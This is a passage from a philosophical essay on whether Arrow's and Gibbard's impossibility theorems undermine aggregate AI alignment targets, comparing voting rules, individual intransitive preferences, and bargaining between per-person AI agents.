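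The other problem is that a real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one reply's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this constraint, a simple reward model can rank one reply above another even when every judge prefers the second. This violates the Pareto condition, which every standard voting rule satisfies. Arrow's theorem doesn't justify the violation, because the developer doesn't gain any other desirable property by giving up the Pareto condition.

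These are reasons to choose the rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues discuss one alternative, the maximal lottery, which responds to a cycle by picking replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other reply or mixture of replies would beat this mixture on average. In Mishra's profile, the model would give output 1 in 50% of cases, output 2 in 40% and output 3 in 10%.

A mathematical argument supports this rule. Suppose the developer wants the highest total utility, each judge compares one pair of replies, and judges usually but not always choose the reply they like better. No rule can guarantee the best total from such data, because the data don't measure how strongly people feel. But when judges' choices respond sharply to differences in utility, the maximal lottery has about the smallest worst-case loss of any rule, measured as the ratio of the best possible total to the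 one achieved. An idealised form of standard training has a worst-case loss at least about twice as large.

A developer with a different aim might have good reason to choose differently. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question it may be unfair to give every user the same answer, since any single answer leaves out some considerations. The system could vary its answers, or it could list a few together, selected by a voting rule designed to elect several winners. Varying the answer would make little sense for a question about the safe dose of a medicine.

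### Who picks the rule

A defender of premise 2 can accept all this and reply that the reasons still don't settle which aggregate target to choose. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say it remains unclear what should replace standard training, and they recommend neither the Borda count nor the maximal lottery. One option they analyse is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what she wants. In Mishra's profile this would give output 1 in 30% of cases, output 2 in 45% and output 3 in 25%. The maximal lottery would make a different output the most common, although both are respectable ways of randomising.

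This shows only that the reasons allow several rules, not that they favour none. Reasons don't determine an exact speed limit either, but a limit of 50 kilometres an hour in a town is not arbitrary in the way 500 would be. If "arbitrary" only means that some other choice would also have been reasonable, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 then looks far too strong, because it would forbid aiming a powerful AI system at a target chosen from several good ones.

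The defender's better argument is about power. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) lists three decisions that the designers of an aggregate target cannot avoid: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Baum (2020) had already argued that these decisions leave society with no single aggregate ethical view for an AI system to follow. The designers can't make these decisions by consulting society's aggregate values, because those values depend on the decisions.

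Designers who know roughly what people want could therefore pick whichever defensible rule produces the result they themselves prefer, then publish the argument for that rule. Baum describes this as choosing an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason. This is a serious problem for Patty and Penn's answer, because the reason designers give need not be their real one. Requiring designers to commit to a rule before they collect any preferences would help only if they couldn't guess the preferences in advance.

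The people whose values count can manipulate the result too. Suppose three judges rank four replies, and the Borda count gives four points for first place down to one for last. The first judge ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. But if the first judge falsely ranks B last, B drops to 9 points and A, her favourite, wins. Random dictatorship removes this temptation, because a judge's ranking matters only if the rule picks her, and then lying can only hurt her. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if people's utilities have a suitably simple form, a separate vote on each choice between two replies also removes it. Both methods ignore how strongly people feel, so a developer who uses either to prevent lying gives up much of what interpersonal comparisons offered.

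Baum worries mainly about cruder ways to change a society's aggregate values, such as spreading disinformation, keeping rivals from taking part or, in the extreme case, killing them. He imagines a country that builds a very powerful AI system and directs it to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country with a stronger army could then kill the first country's population, and the system would follow the values of the survivors. If AI systems counted as members of society, somebody could outvote everyone else by copying software. A better formula for combining values would not prevent any of this. Baum concludes that, to judge manipulation, designers need an ethical standard that they do not derive from society's aggregate values.

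Supporters of aggregate targets have no complete answer to this, but per-person alignment may not avoid the problem. Baum notes that aligning a system to one individual can itself count as social choice, with a society of one. Someone has still decided whose values count. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) argue that designers who combine people's views must still weigh moral considerations against each other, and that combining the views often just hides where they did so.

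## Is one person's set of values free of the same problem?

Premise 4 is that one person's values are a well-defined target. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, calls it commonplace to think that individual choice is much less problematic than collective choice. On this view, a person's choices reflect her values, which economists know how to measure. If her choices satisfy certain consistency axioms, an economist can represent her as maximising expected utility. But the axioms include transitivity, so the method works only for someone whose preferences are already consistent, and it can't show that everyone's are.

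### Criteria in place of voters

Suppose the top-floor owner has to tell her AI system which new roof to argue for. She cares about her share of the cost, how long the roof will last and how loud the rain will be in her bedroom.

| Roof | Her share of the cost | Expected life | Noise in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | €2,000 | 15 years | moderate |
| Metal | €5,000 | 60 years | loud |
| Tiles | €8,000 | 50 years | quiet |

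Someone choosing a roof thinks price, durability and quietness matter equally, so she prefers whichever roof is better on two of the three. Felt beats metal because it is cheaper and quieter. Metal beats tiles because it is cheaper and lasts longer. But tiles beat felt because they last longer and are quieter. Her preferences form a cycle, as a group's can under majority voting in Condorcet's paradox, with her criteria in place of the voters.

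Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe the problems such a cycle can cause. As with the outputs in Mishra's profile, the order in which her system presents the roofs can decide which one wins. She could also lose money by paying a little to switch from metal to felt, a little more to switch to tiles, and more again to get back to metal. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that demanding a bigger margin doesn't remove the problem, since even choosing whatever is better on eleven criteria out of twelve can produce a cycle if there are at least twelve options.

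Arrow's theorem also applies to one person's values, with criteria as the voters and the person's way of combining them as the aggregation rule. The Pareto condition then requires that an option that is better on every criterion be better overall. A dictator is a criterion whose ranking always prevails. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to individual decision-makers in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, treats the parts of a person's identity, such as her religion, as the voters. The voters could also be the same person at different times, if she wants one thing in the morning and another at midnight.

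The same problem arises in other fields. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to scientists who choose between theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Some engineers had hoped the theorem would not apply to them because their criteria are usually simple: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Gaertner gives a counterexample in which four designs are ranked by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Each ranking makes sense on its own, but together they put three of the designs in a cycle.

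Two of Arrow's conditions are easier to question inside one person. The first is non-dictatorship. A dictator among voters is objectionable, but someone who always puts honesty first is not oppressing her other values. In the debate over scientific theories, Marcel Weber was willing to let fruitfulness be a dictator, while Okasha considered and rejected giving accuracy that role. The second is unrestricted domain. Michael Morreau argues that the criteria for judging theories don't produce enough different rankings to justify it. Binder has a good answer for personal values, which is that the procedure should work for people whose values differ. A developer who builds one method for learning the values of millions of users needs such a procedure.

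### May's experiment

The best-known evidence that real people have such cycles comes from Kenneth May's 1954 paper, *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. May argued that we should expect people's preferences to be cyclic when they judge by many criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
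|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

According to *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004), the students saw only two partners at a time, compared the pairs on different occasions, and could not call any pair a tie. Seventeen of them (27%) gave circular answers, all choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. Someone who picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria would make the same choices. Of the 45 students with consistent rankings, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence.

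Chance alone could produce about seventeen cycles. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so 62 students tossing coins would produce about 15 cycles. But random cycles would run in both directions, and all seventeen ran in the direction May's explanation predicts. The chance of that is about one in 131,000. So the students were not guessing, though this doesn't prove that any particular student had settled circular preferences. Each student judged each pair only once, and someone who found two partners equally attractive still had to choose.

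Moscati reports that the sociologist Arnold Rose tested this by having 74 students judge which crime was more serious in every possible pair from a list of 13, and then repeating the test two months later. Rose counted 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, and only three students had none. But more than 90% of the patterns from the first test did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together. Rose attributed the patterns to carelessness and to forced choices between crimes that the students thought equally bad.

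Andreas Papandreou also found little sign of circular preferences. He tested 18 students on bundles of tickets, and at least 87% of the 810 cases were compatible with a probabilistic form of transitivity. But his test has little bearing on May's explanation, because the bundles in each comparison mixed only two kinds of ticket, such as basketball and symphony tickets, and a two-out-of-three majority requires three criteria.

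Wang, He and He returned to May's subject more recently in *Transitive Mate Preferences*. They had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners and found that models with transitive preferences explained the choices better than models without them. By contrast, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of simple lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on random error.

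Bar-Hillel and Margalit use three lotteries to show how one person's preferences can form a cycle. Lottery A always pays 3. B pays 2 with 60% probability and 5 otherwise. C pays 1 with 40% probability and 4 otherwise. A pays more than B 60% of the time, B pays more than C 64% of the time, and C pays more than A 60% of the time. Someone who always wants the lottery that is likelier to pay more has a clear aim, but she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The decision theorist Fishburn thinks reasonable people sometimes hold cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings.

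The experiments suggest that most people can rank most options consistently, at least when there are few options. This partly supports premise 4. But a consistent ranking may still depend on which rule a person happened to use, and premise 2 was based on the same complaint about aggregate targets.

### Weighing one's own reasons

A defender of premise 4 can reply that a person knows not only how her criteria rank the options but also how much each difference matters to her. Arrow's framework excludes this information about strength. Allowing comparisons of strength between people is a known way to avoid his impossibility result, and such comparisons look much easier within one person.

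Suppose the top-floor owner would pay €150 for each year a roof lasts, €1,000 to go from loud rain to moderate, and another €1,000 to go from moderate to quiet. After subtracting the cost, metal is worth €4,000 to her, tiles €1,500 and felt €1,250, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. If each step in quietness were worth €2,500 instead, tiles would come first with €4,500, ahead of metal with €4,000 and felt with €2,750. The ranking depends on her rates of exchange, which she sets herself. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think people can make trade-offs like this, and are more inclined to when they notice that their preferences form a cycle.

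She also has to use the numbers consistently. In an example that Bar-Hillel and Margalit take from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer prefers the job candidate with the higher IQ, unless the scores are less than three points apart, when he prefers the one with more experience. Suppose three candidates have scores of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and no years of experience, respectively. (The published example gives the last score as 120, but that is three points from 117, so the rule produces no cycle.) The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on IQ. If the employer counted a year of experience as worth one IQ point, the cycle would disappear. The cycle does little harm in any case, since the rule departs from the IQ ranking only when two candidates are nearly equal in IQ.

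Larger conflicts are harder to resolve. Binder cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that many people think being a parent is inconsistent with ranking their children against sums of money. Such a person thinks there shouldn't be an exchange rate between the two. Gaertner reports a similar dispute about science. Okasha thought that richer information could rescue the choice between theories, but Jacob Stegenga replied that in most interesting cases scientists can only rank theories on each criterion and cannot compare strengths across criteria.

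Comparing the strength of a person's preferences is even harder when the preferences are held at different times. Someone who wants to spend money at night but wants to save it the next morning will probably give a different answer each time about how much the spending matters. The person can only compare those answers at some particular time, when one preference or the other may influence the judgment.

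So the reply supports premise 4 for choices like the roof, but leaves it doubtful for some of the choices people care about most. It also weakens the argument as a whole, because supporters of aggregate targets can ask why, if comparing strengths is a good way to avoid Arrow's theorem within one person, it isn't also a good way between people. The defender can plausibly answer that comparisons between people are much less reliable. But then her objection to aggregate targets is that they need information that is hard to get, not that every aggregation rule violates one of Arrow's conditions.

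### Authority over one's own conflicts

The defender has another reply, which works even if the top-floor owner has no exchange rates. Suppose she tosses a coin and tells her system to argue for tiles. Her choice is arbitrary, but nobody else has grounds to complain, because it only settles what she will ask for, and the other owners' systems can ask for something else. If the developer of one shared system tossed a coin between the owners' rankings, the owners who lost could reasonably ask what gave the developer the right to choose for them.

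Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that group choice and individual choice seem to call on different intuitions, and two of their cases fit this reply. A benevolent dictator who wants to give his subjects the programme they would have chosen for themselves is one person, but the ethics of group choice seem to apply to his decision. A panel of doctors choosing a treatment for one patient is a group, but perhaps it should meet the standards for individual choice, since only the patient's welfare counts. In both cases, whom the decision is for matters, not how many people make it. The developer of an aggregate target is in the dictator's position, while a system aligned to one person is more like the panel of doctors.

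This appeal to authority is a good defence of per-person alignment, but it changes premise 4. The original premise is that a person's values already provide a well-defined target. The new one is that they may not, but she is entitled to settle the matter herself. Premise 3 has to change too, because it rules out aiming a powerful AI system at any arbitrary target, including one she chooses by coin toss. A better version would be that nobody should impose an arbitrary target on people without the authority to do so.

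That is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, and it doesn't rule out every aggregate target. Suppose all the owners had agreed in advance to accept the votes of a residents' meeting. The meeting would then have the authority to choose one defensible aggregation rule over another, much as the top-floor owner has the authority to toss her coin. The dispute would be about who has authority over what, and the defender would have to show that no group has the authority to set a shared target for AI.

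A person's authority over herself is also limited to her own affairs. A building's roof affects everyone who lives there, so her right to decide what to ask for doesn't give her a right to get it. Her authority may not fully cover her own future either. If she tells her AI system at thirty to spend everything she earns, she will be poor at seventy, and her older self will have had no say. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should regard great imprudence as morally wrong, because we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. Anyone who agrees will think that an arbitrary settlement within one life may wrong that person's future self.

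### Which self an agent serves

Even if the top-floor owner is entitled to settle her own conflicts, her AI system has no such authority unless she gives it some. The system therefore has to recognise whether she has settled a conflict or only issued an instruction. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, makes this the central problem of delegating to AI agents. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a game between a person's present and future selves. Schrage argues that an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still serve the wrong principal, because it sides with whichever self gives them.

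In Schrage's example, a company's chief financial officer has an agent that manages contracts with suppliers. She has told it to flag any renewal that raises the cost by more than 5% before accepting it, but at 11pm she tells it to accept one anyway. The agent records the conflict and asks her to decide. Always obeying the latest instruction would mean acting on what she said while tired, while always enforcing the earlier rule would stop her from changing her mind for good reasons.

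He would have people write a "charter" for their agents, which says what the agent may do, what it should question and when it must ask. A person's charter has authority over their later instructions because they wrote it after reflection, away from temptation and willing to be judged by the results. They can still revise it. For important decisions, the agent would ask what has changed in their assumptions, criteria for success, constraints or trade-offs, and wouldn't accept a simple confirmation.

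This is a sensible way to put the appeal to authority into practice, because it returns the decision to the person who has the conflict. But it doesn't treat her selves neutrally. The renewal doesn't go through while the agent waits for an answer, so the self who wrote the charter prevails for the night. That may be the right result, but it rests on the view that reflective decisions deserve more weight, which is a judgement about how to combine the selves. Schrage accepts that no sovereign self stands above the others to make this judgement. He also says that his paper uses the vocabulary of game theory but not its mathematics, and he reports no trial of the design.

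Schrage rejects premise 4 more directly when he discusses alignment. He thinks that aligning an agent to someone's stated preferences fixes it to a snapshot, while she keeps making and revising the commitments that define her. Her creative self and the self that needs rest can't be compared on a common scale, so she has to choose which to become. This fits the appeal to authority well, provided she makes the choice herself. But Schrage warns that every default setting is in effect a decision made for the user. If most people never write a charter, the companies that supply their agents will decide which self the agents obey, and a person's authority over herself does not justify a decision that somebody else made for her.

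## Does bargaining avoid the theorems or meet them in another form?

Premise 5 is that AI systems aligned to individuals can settle conflicts by bargaining, and that bargaining needs no aggregation rule. Economists debated a very similar claim about markets in the 1950s.

The claim's best-known defender was James Buchanan, whose *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) replied to the first edition of Arrow's book. He thought Arrow had made a philosophical mistake. He argued that only individuals have goals, so only individuals can be rational or irrational, and that calling a group irrational because its choices form a cycle credits it with "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components". In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock again treat the individual as the only real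 decision-maker.

Buchanan didn't think cycles were a fault in voting. He preferred them to a fixed majority that always gets its way, because in a cycle today's losers can reopen the question tomorrow. He thought nobody in a market makes a collective decision at all. You buy shoes, your neighbour buys a book, and nobody chooses the resulting distribution of shoes and books. So he saw no reason to ask whether "society" ranks it consistently.

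Buchanan's argument carries over easily to per-person alignment. When the two flat owners' AI systems agree to split the budget evenly, each system is pursuing its own principal's goals, and no third goal belongs to the building. An AI system with an aggregate target, by contrast, acts as a single agent with a single objective, so it is fair to demand that the objective not rank options in a cycle. The argument therefore gives the defender of premise 5 a principled reason to hold aggregate targets to Arrow's conditions without holding bargaining to them.

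Markets have another advantage over votes, which Boettke and Leeson call unbundling in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*. A vote gives everyone the same result, while a market can give different people different things. If Ana wants blunt answers from her chatbot and Ben wants gentle ones, nobody has to combine their preferences. But unbundling doesn't help in one of Boettke and Leeson's own examples, where three council members must decide whether a vacant lot will become a park, a parking garage or a school. Their rankings form a cycle, and the town has only one lot, so they can't each get their own choice. Premise 5 has to cover cases like this, because these are the conflicts that remain once everyone has her own AI system.

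### Arrow's and Sen's replies

Arrow applied his theorem to markets as well as voting. *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Denis, 2017) collects the passages where Arrow discusses markets. He regarded voting and the market as two methods of "amalgamating the tastes of many individuals". His alternatives are whole states of society, including who owns what, so people who trade move society from one alternative to another even if nobody has the overall result in mind. He found that the impossibility remains even when people care only about their own consumption, an assumption that excludes many preference profiles. In a footnote to the 1963 edition, he reasoned that the market satisfies independence and so must violate the condition that requires a consistent collective ranking.

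Buchanan could agree with that footnote and still ask why anyone should want a consistent collective ranking. Arrow answered in the same edition. He used "collective rationality" to mean only that the choices a procedure produces from different sets of options fit together as if they came from one ranking, which doesn't require a group mind. He wanted this consistency because the final choice should not depend on the path people take to reach it.

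According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow did not develop the idea further, and Charles Plott worked it out in 1973. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. The procedure is path independent if the final choice is the same however the group divides the options. Majority voting is not path independent on Mishra's profile, where the order of the contests decides which output wins.

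This is a good answer to Buchanan. If a negotiation between AI systems were path dependent, the company hosting it could influence the deal by deciding which proposals come up first. Someone who thinks only individuals have goals can still object to that, because individuals would lose by it.

Denis goes further and thinks we should give Buchanan's critique no weight. He is persuasive about cycles. Arrow asked what a group should choose today from the options it has, and people can reopen the question tomorrow under any rule, whether or not today's choice was consistent. But Denis is too quick to dismiss the point about group minds. Arrow's definition of collective rationality is harmless, as Denis says, but we need the argument about paths to show that a process should satisfy it.

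In *Rationality and Social Choice* (1995), Amartya Sen granted that Buchanan's objection has some force against procedures such as elections and markets, which needn't behave as a rational person would. He thought judgements about social welfare were different, because someone who claims that one outcome is better for society than another ought to be consistent. Sen also argued that giving up consistency is not enough to avoid the impossibility results, since one can prove results like Arrow's without requiring a group's choices from different sets of options to be consistent with each other. According to The New York Review of Books, he devoted much of his later book *Rationality and Freedom* to critics who, like Buchanan and the philosopher Robert Nozick, doubt that a society can choose anything.

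Bargaining between AI systems is a procedure, so Sen's concession helps the defender of premise 5. But the concession does not cover a government or developer that recommends bargaining because the results will be good for society. That is a welfare judgement, which requires some way to compare the results.

### The relocation claim

The relocation claim is that leaving conflicts to bargaining moves the impossibility problem elsewhere instead of removing it. The claim is easiest to assess when written in symbols.

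Let X be the set of possible outcomes, and let Rᵢ be person i's ranking of them. Her AI system turns this ranking into a strategy σᵢ(Rᵢ), a complete plan for what to propose, accept and refuse at every stage of the negotiation. The protocol is a function g that takes everyone's strategies and returns an outcome, which is the fallback point if the systems don't agree. For n people, the whole arrangement is then

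F(R₁, …, Rₙ) = g(σ₁(R₁), …, σₙ(Rₙ)).

F takes a preference profile and returns an outcome, so it is an aggregation rule, though nobody had to design it as a whole. One company may have written the protocol and several others the negotiating systems, but the protocol and systems together determine an outcome for every profile. So the second half of premise 5 is false as it stands, because bargaining always amounts to an aggregation rule, even if nobody chooses one.

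Buchanan denied something close to this. He thought a process could produce consistent choices even if no rule mapped individual values to a social ordering. Denis replies that any regular process follows a rule, whether or not anyone can write it down. That is right for regular processes, but the result of human haggling may depend on who is tired or who bluffs well, which are not part of a preference profile. Such factors are easier to pin down with AI systems, because software with fixed settings and inputs does the same thing each time. If the systems also choose at random, F returns a probability for each outcome. If their behaviour depends on past dealings or on their beliefs about one another, we can hold these facts constant and ask how the outcome varies with people's rankings.

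More importantly, bargaining can respond to how strongly people feel. Denis builds a defence of markets on this and thinks it more promising than Buchanan's. Suppose one buyer will pay £5 for an item and another will pay £6. The market gives it to the second buyer, and so compares the two people on a common scale. Arrow's proof assumes that the procedure uses only rankings, so it doesn't apply here.

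However, this comparison depends partly on wealth. As Denis notes, the first buyer may get more pleasure from the item but offer less because she is poorer. A government could avoid Arrow's theorem without a market by giving voters a limited budget of votes to spread over many issues. Krier's advocates mostly bargain in money, so they may well avoid the theorem, but they do so through an interpersonal comparison that counts a pound the same whoever spends it. The designer of an aggregate target may also use interpersonal comparisons, and can choose a different scale.

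Even when bargaining uses only rankings, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to F, because F returns one outcome rather than a ranking of all outcomes. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives a version of the theorem for choices. This version replaces the collective ranking with the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a group chooses x when y is available, it should never choose y and reject x when both are available. No choice rule satisfies this axiom together with the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship. A follower of Buchanan will reject the axiom, since it asks a group to choose as a consistent person would. Whether bargaining avoids the theorems therefore depends on what becomes possible once a group may be less consistent than a person.

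### Vetoes for everyone

Plott showed that path independence requires less than Arrow assumed. The group's strict preferences must be transitive, but its ties needn't be. The group can treat x and y as tied, and y and z as tied, and still rank x above z. Gibbard found in a 1969 paper that, in this case, Arrow's other conditions create an oligarchy in which each member has a veto.

Mishra's profile shows how that happens. Suppose a rule ranks one output above another whenever at least 55% of people prefer it. The first and third blocks (30% and 25%) prefer output 1 to output 2, so the rule ranks 1 above 2. The first and second blocks (30% and 45%) prefer output 2 to output 3, so it ranks 2 above 3. By transitivity, it must rank 1 above 3, even though only the first block prefers 1 to 3 and the other 70% of people disagree. By independence, it must also rank 1 above 3 in any other profile where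 people have the same preferences between these two outputs. A further step extends the first block's power to every pair of outputs.

If the rule treats people equally, any other 30% must have the same power. But two separate groups of 30% can want opposite things, and the rule can't satisfy both, so no rule of this kind can give every group of 55% its way. The argument also works for groups of 75% or 99%, because the members that two such groups share also get their way. Repeatedly taking the overlap eventually produces two groups with no members in common, which can't both always get their way. So only the whole population can always get its way, and everyone has a veto because the rule can't rank x above y if anybody objects.

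A group might instead refuse to compare some alternatives. John Weymark showed in 1984 that an oligarchy also appears if the collective ranking is transitive but may be incomplete. If everyone is treated equally, the natural result is a unanimity rule, which ranks x at least as high as y only if everybody does. In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) think such a rule may suit a small committee that values unanimity, but they consider it impractical wherever preferences are bound to conflict.

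The weakest requirement a group could place on its ranking is that it contain no cycles. Some rules meet this requirement without giving anyone a veto, at least when there are few alternatives. Holliday and Kelley describe one that ranks x above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the people who aren't indifferent between them prefer x, where m is the number of alternatives. With three outputs, the threshold is two thirds. In Mishra's profile, output 2 then ranks above output 3 (75% prefer it) and output 3 ranks above output 1 (70%), but outputs 1 and 2 tie because only 55% prefer output 1. Output 2 is the only one that no other output beats, and no individual has a veto.

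With 100 possible replies, however, the threshold is 99%. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem of Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about rules that avoid cycles, satisfy independence, treat all alternatives alike and never count extra support against an alternative. Under such a rule, at least one person has a veto when there are at least as many alternatives as people, and everyone has one if the rule also treats people equally. A language model that writes free text can produce far more replies than it has users. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had already shown in 1972 that if one person's change of mind must be enough to break a tie, three alternatives and four people are enough to give somebody a veto. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* concludes that weaker consistency requirements do little to avoid such results.

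A defender of bargaining could weaken independence instead, as Holliday and Kelley do. In their version, the case for x over y still rests on how people rank these two, but how strong that case must be can depend on the rest of the profile. Two people out of three might be enough to put x above y in one profile but not in another where the same margins would create a cycle. Bargaining arguably works somewhat like this already, since whether the parties agree on x or y may depend on what they think of a third deal. But the Borda count also violates independence. A defender who takes this route has one more aggregation rule to compare with the others, and she can't object to an aggregate target merely because its rule violates one of Arrow's conditions.

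### Three outputs under unanimous consent

The unanimity rule, which looks impractical for an election, is close to what people normally mean by bargaining, because a deal needs every party's agreement. In Krier's example of a building in a residential neighbourhood, the developer has to find a price that every homeowner would accept.

Suppose each person in Mishra's profile has an AI system that bargains for her, the whole group has to use the same output, and no money can change hands. One output is already in use and stays in use until everyone agrees to replace it.

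| Output in use | Proposed replacement | Share who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 25% |

Under unanimous consent, whichever output is the fallback stays, because for every alternative somebody prefers the fallback. Better AI systems would not change this, since the obstacle is what people prefer, not the effort of negotiating. If output 3 is the fallback, the 25% who like it best can keep it although the other 75% prefer output 2, and even one person with their preferences could do the same. Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff at least gave answers that depended on what people want, whereas the answer for this profile under unanimous consent depends only on where the group started.

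Unanimous consent is path independent in Plott's sense, but only because it leaves all three outputs tied however people divide them up. The group can use only one output, so something other than the collective ranking has to break the tie, and here the fallback does.

A worse fallback can make agreement possible without settling which agreement people reach. If the chatbot gives no reply until people agree, and everyone likes that least, all three outputs are improvements and people could agree on any of them. The two flat owners are in this position, since both prefer the roof, the garden and the even split to leaving the money in the bank. But once their systems have signed one of these deals, the owners won't both agree to exchange it for another. The top-floor owner therefore does best if the roof is the first of the three to be proposed. The order of proposals can decide the outcome,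 which is what Arrow wanted to prevent. A bargaining solution would remove this dependence on order by specifying one deal in advance, but somebody has to choose the bargaining solution.

Side payments might let the group in the table move away from its fallback. If the 75% who prefer output 2 to output 3 could compensate the rest, everyone might agree to switch to output 2. How well this works depends on whether people can find out what compensation the others would really accept.

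### Gibbard's theorem about strategies

Another theorem, which Gibbard published in 1973, applies to bargaining without any assumption about collective rankings. It concerns game forms, which consist of a list of the strategies open to each player and a function that turns the players' choices into an outcome, like the protocol g above. A game form can be an election, an auction or a negotiation with many rounds of offers.

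A strategy is dominant for a player if it is at least as good for her as any other, whatever the other players do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and every player has a dominant strategy however she ranks the outcomes, then one player is a dictator, meaning she can bring about any possible outcome by herself.

A simple protocol for the flat owners shows what this excludes. Each owner's system privately names the roof, the garden or the even split. If both name the same option, the money is spent that way. Otherwise it stays in the bank. The top-floor owner likes the roof best, but she prefers the garden to leaving the money in the bank, so her system should name the garden if the other system will. Its best choice depends on what the other system does, so it has no dominant strategy.

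Suppose instead that the top-floor owner's system makes one proposal and the other system accepts or refuses it. The second system now has a dominant strategy: accept whatever its principal prefers to leaving the money in the bank. But the first system still has to guess what the other will accept. It should propose the roof if the other system would accept that, and the even split if the other would refuse the roof but accept a split. A protocol that let the top-floor owner decide alone would end the guessing, but it would make her a dictator.

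Gibbard derived his theorem from Arrow's. Suppose every player had a dominant strategy for every possible ranking, and each AI system played it. Then nobody could gain under F by giving her system a false ranking. To build a collective ranking from F, take any two outcomes x and y, move them to the top of everyone's ranking without changing anyone's preference between them, and rank whichever one F selects above the other. The order of the other outcomes doesn't affect F's choice, so the collective ranking satisfies Arrow's independence condition. Gibbard showed that it also satisfies the Pareto condition and is transitive. Arrow's theorem then implies that somebody is a dictator.

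So an AI system that is perfectly loyal to its principal will sometimes serve her best by predicting what the other systems will do and asking for something other than her first choice. This means bargaining outcomes can depend on tactics as well as on people's real preferences, but so can the results of voting rules such as the Borda count. Gibbard's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an aggregate target to bargaining, or the reverse.

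The theorem also has limits. It assumes that people might rank the outcomes in any order. When people's preferences for money have a simple form, some protocols that use payments can do better. The theorem covers only protocols that don't use randomness, so it doesn't apply to random dictatorship. A system without a dominant strategy may still have a good strategy if it can predict well what the other systems will do.

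### Consent in place of a pattern

The defender of premise 5 can accept all these results and deny that they matter. The theorems are about F, which describes what a bargaining system would do for every profile people might have, but real people have one profile and negotiate once. If each of them freely agreed to the outcome, she can justify it to any of them by pointing to that agreement, without having to show that the group would have chosen consistently if its members had wanted other things.

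Nozick made the best-known argument of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a society has whatever distribution of wealth you think is fair, and a million people each choose to pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up much richer than anyone else, and the new distribution no longer fits your pattern. Nozick asks who could complain, given that the people who paid were entitled to their money and chose to spend it that way. Buchanan took a similar view of efficiency, which the economist Geoffrey Brennan explains in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* he saw as emerging from the process of exchange. On this view, we have no separate measure of what is best for the group to check the parties' agreement against.

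Consent also explains why a defender might welcome the vetoes. Essential Scholars (2023) presents Buchanan's view that any voting rule short of unanimity lets some people impose burdens on others without their consent, and that simple majority and two-thirds majority differ only in degree. If everyone has a veto, nobody has to live with a change she rejected. An aggregate target doesn't protect users in this way when it overrides their preferences.

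This is the defender's best answer, and it rescues a revised form of premise 5. Bargaining does amount to an aggregation rule, but an agreement can be legitimate even if the rule violates Arrow's conditions, because the people bound by the agreement accepted it. However, if consent can exempt bargaining from Arrow's conditions, it can also exempt an aggregate target. Buchanan regarded majority rule as one of many justifiable ways to make political decisions. Arrow pointed out that Buchanan and Tullock make the choice of a constitution the central step in collective decisions, and people might all agree to a constitution that lets majorities decide, since getting everybody's agreement each time takes a lot of time and effort. Users could accept an aggregate target in the same way. The defender's complaint about existing aggregate targets would then be that nobody asked the users, and that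 complaint has little to do with Arrow's theorem.

Consent also justifies only what people agreed to. Chamberlain's spectators handed over their money voluntarily, but Nozick's argument starts from a distribution that you already think is fair. In Mishra's profile, if output 3 is the fallback, it stands because the 75% who prefer output 2 failed to persuade everyone else to replace it. Their systems made no deal, so no agreement could justify output 3 to them.

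## Individual rights and mutual benefit: Sen's paradox

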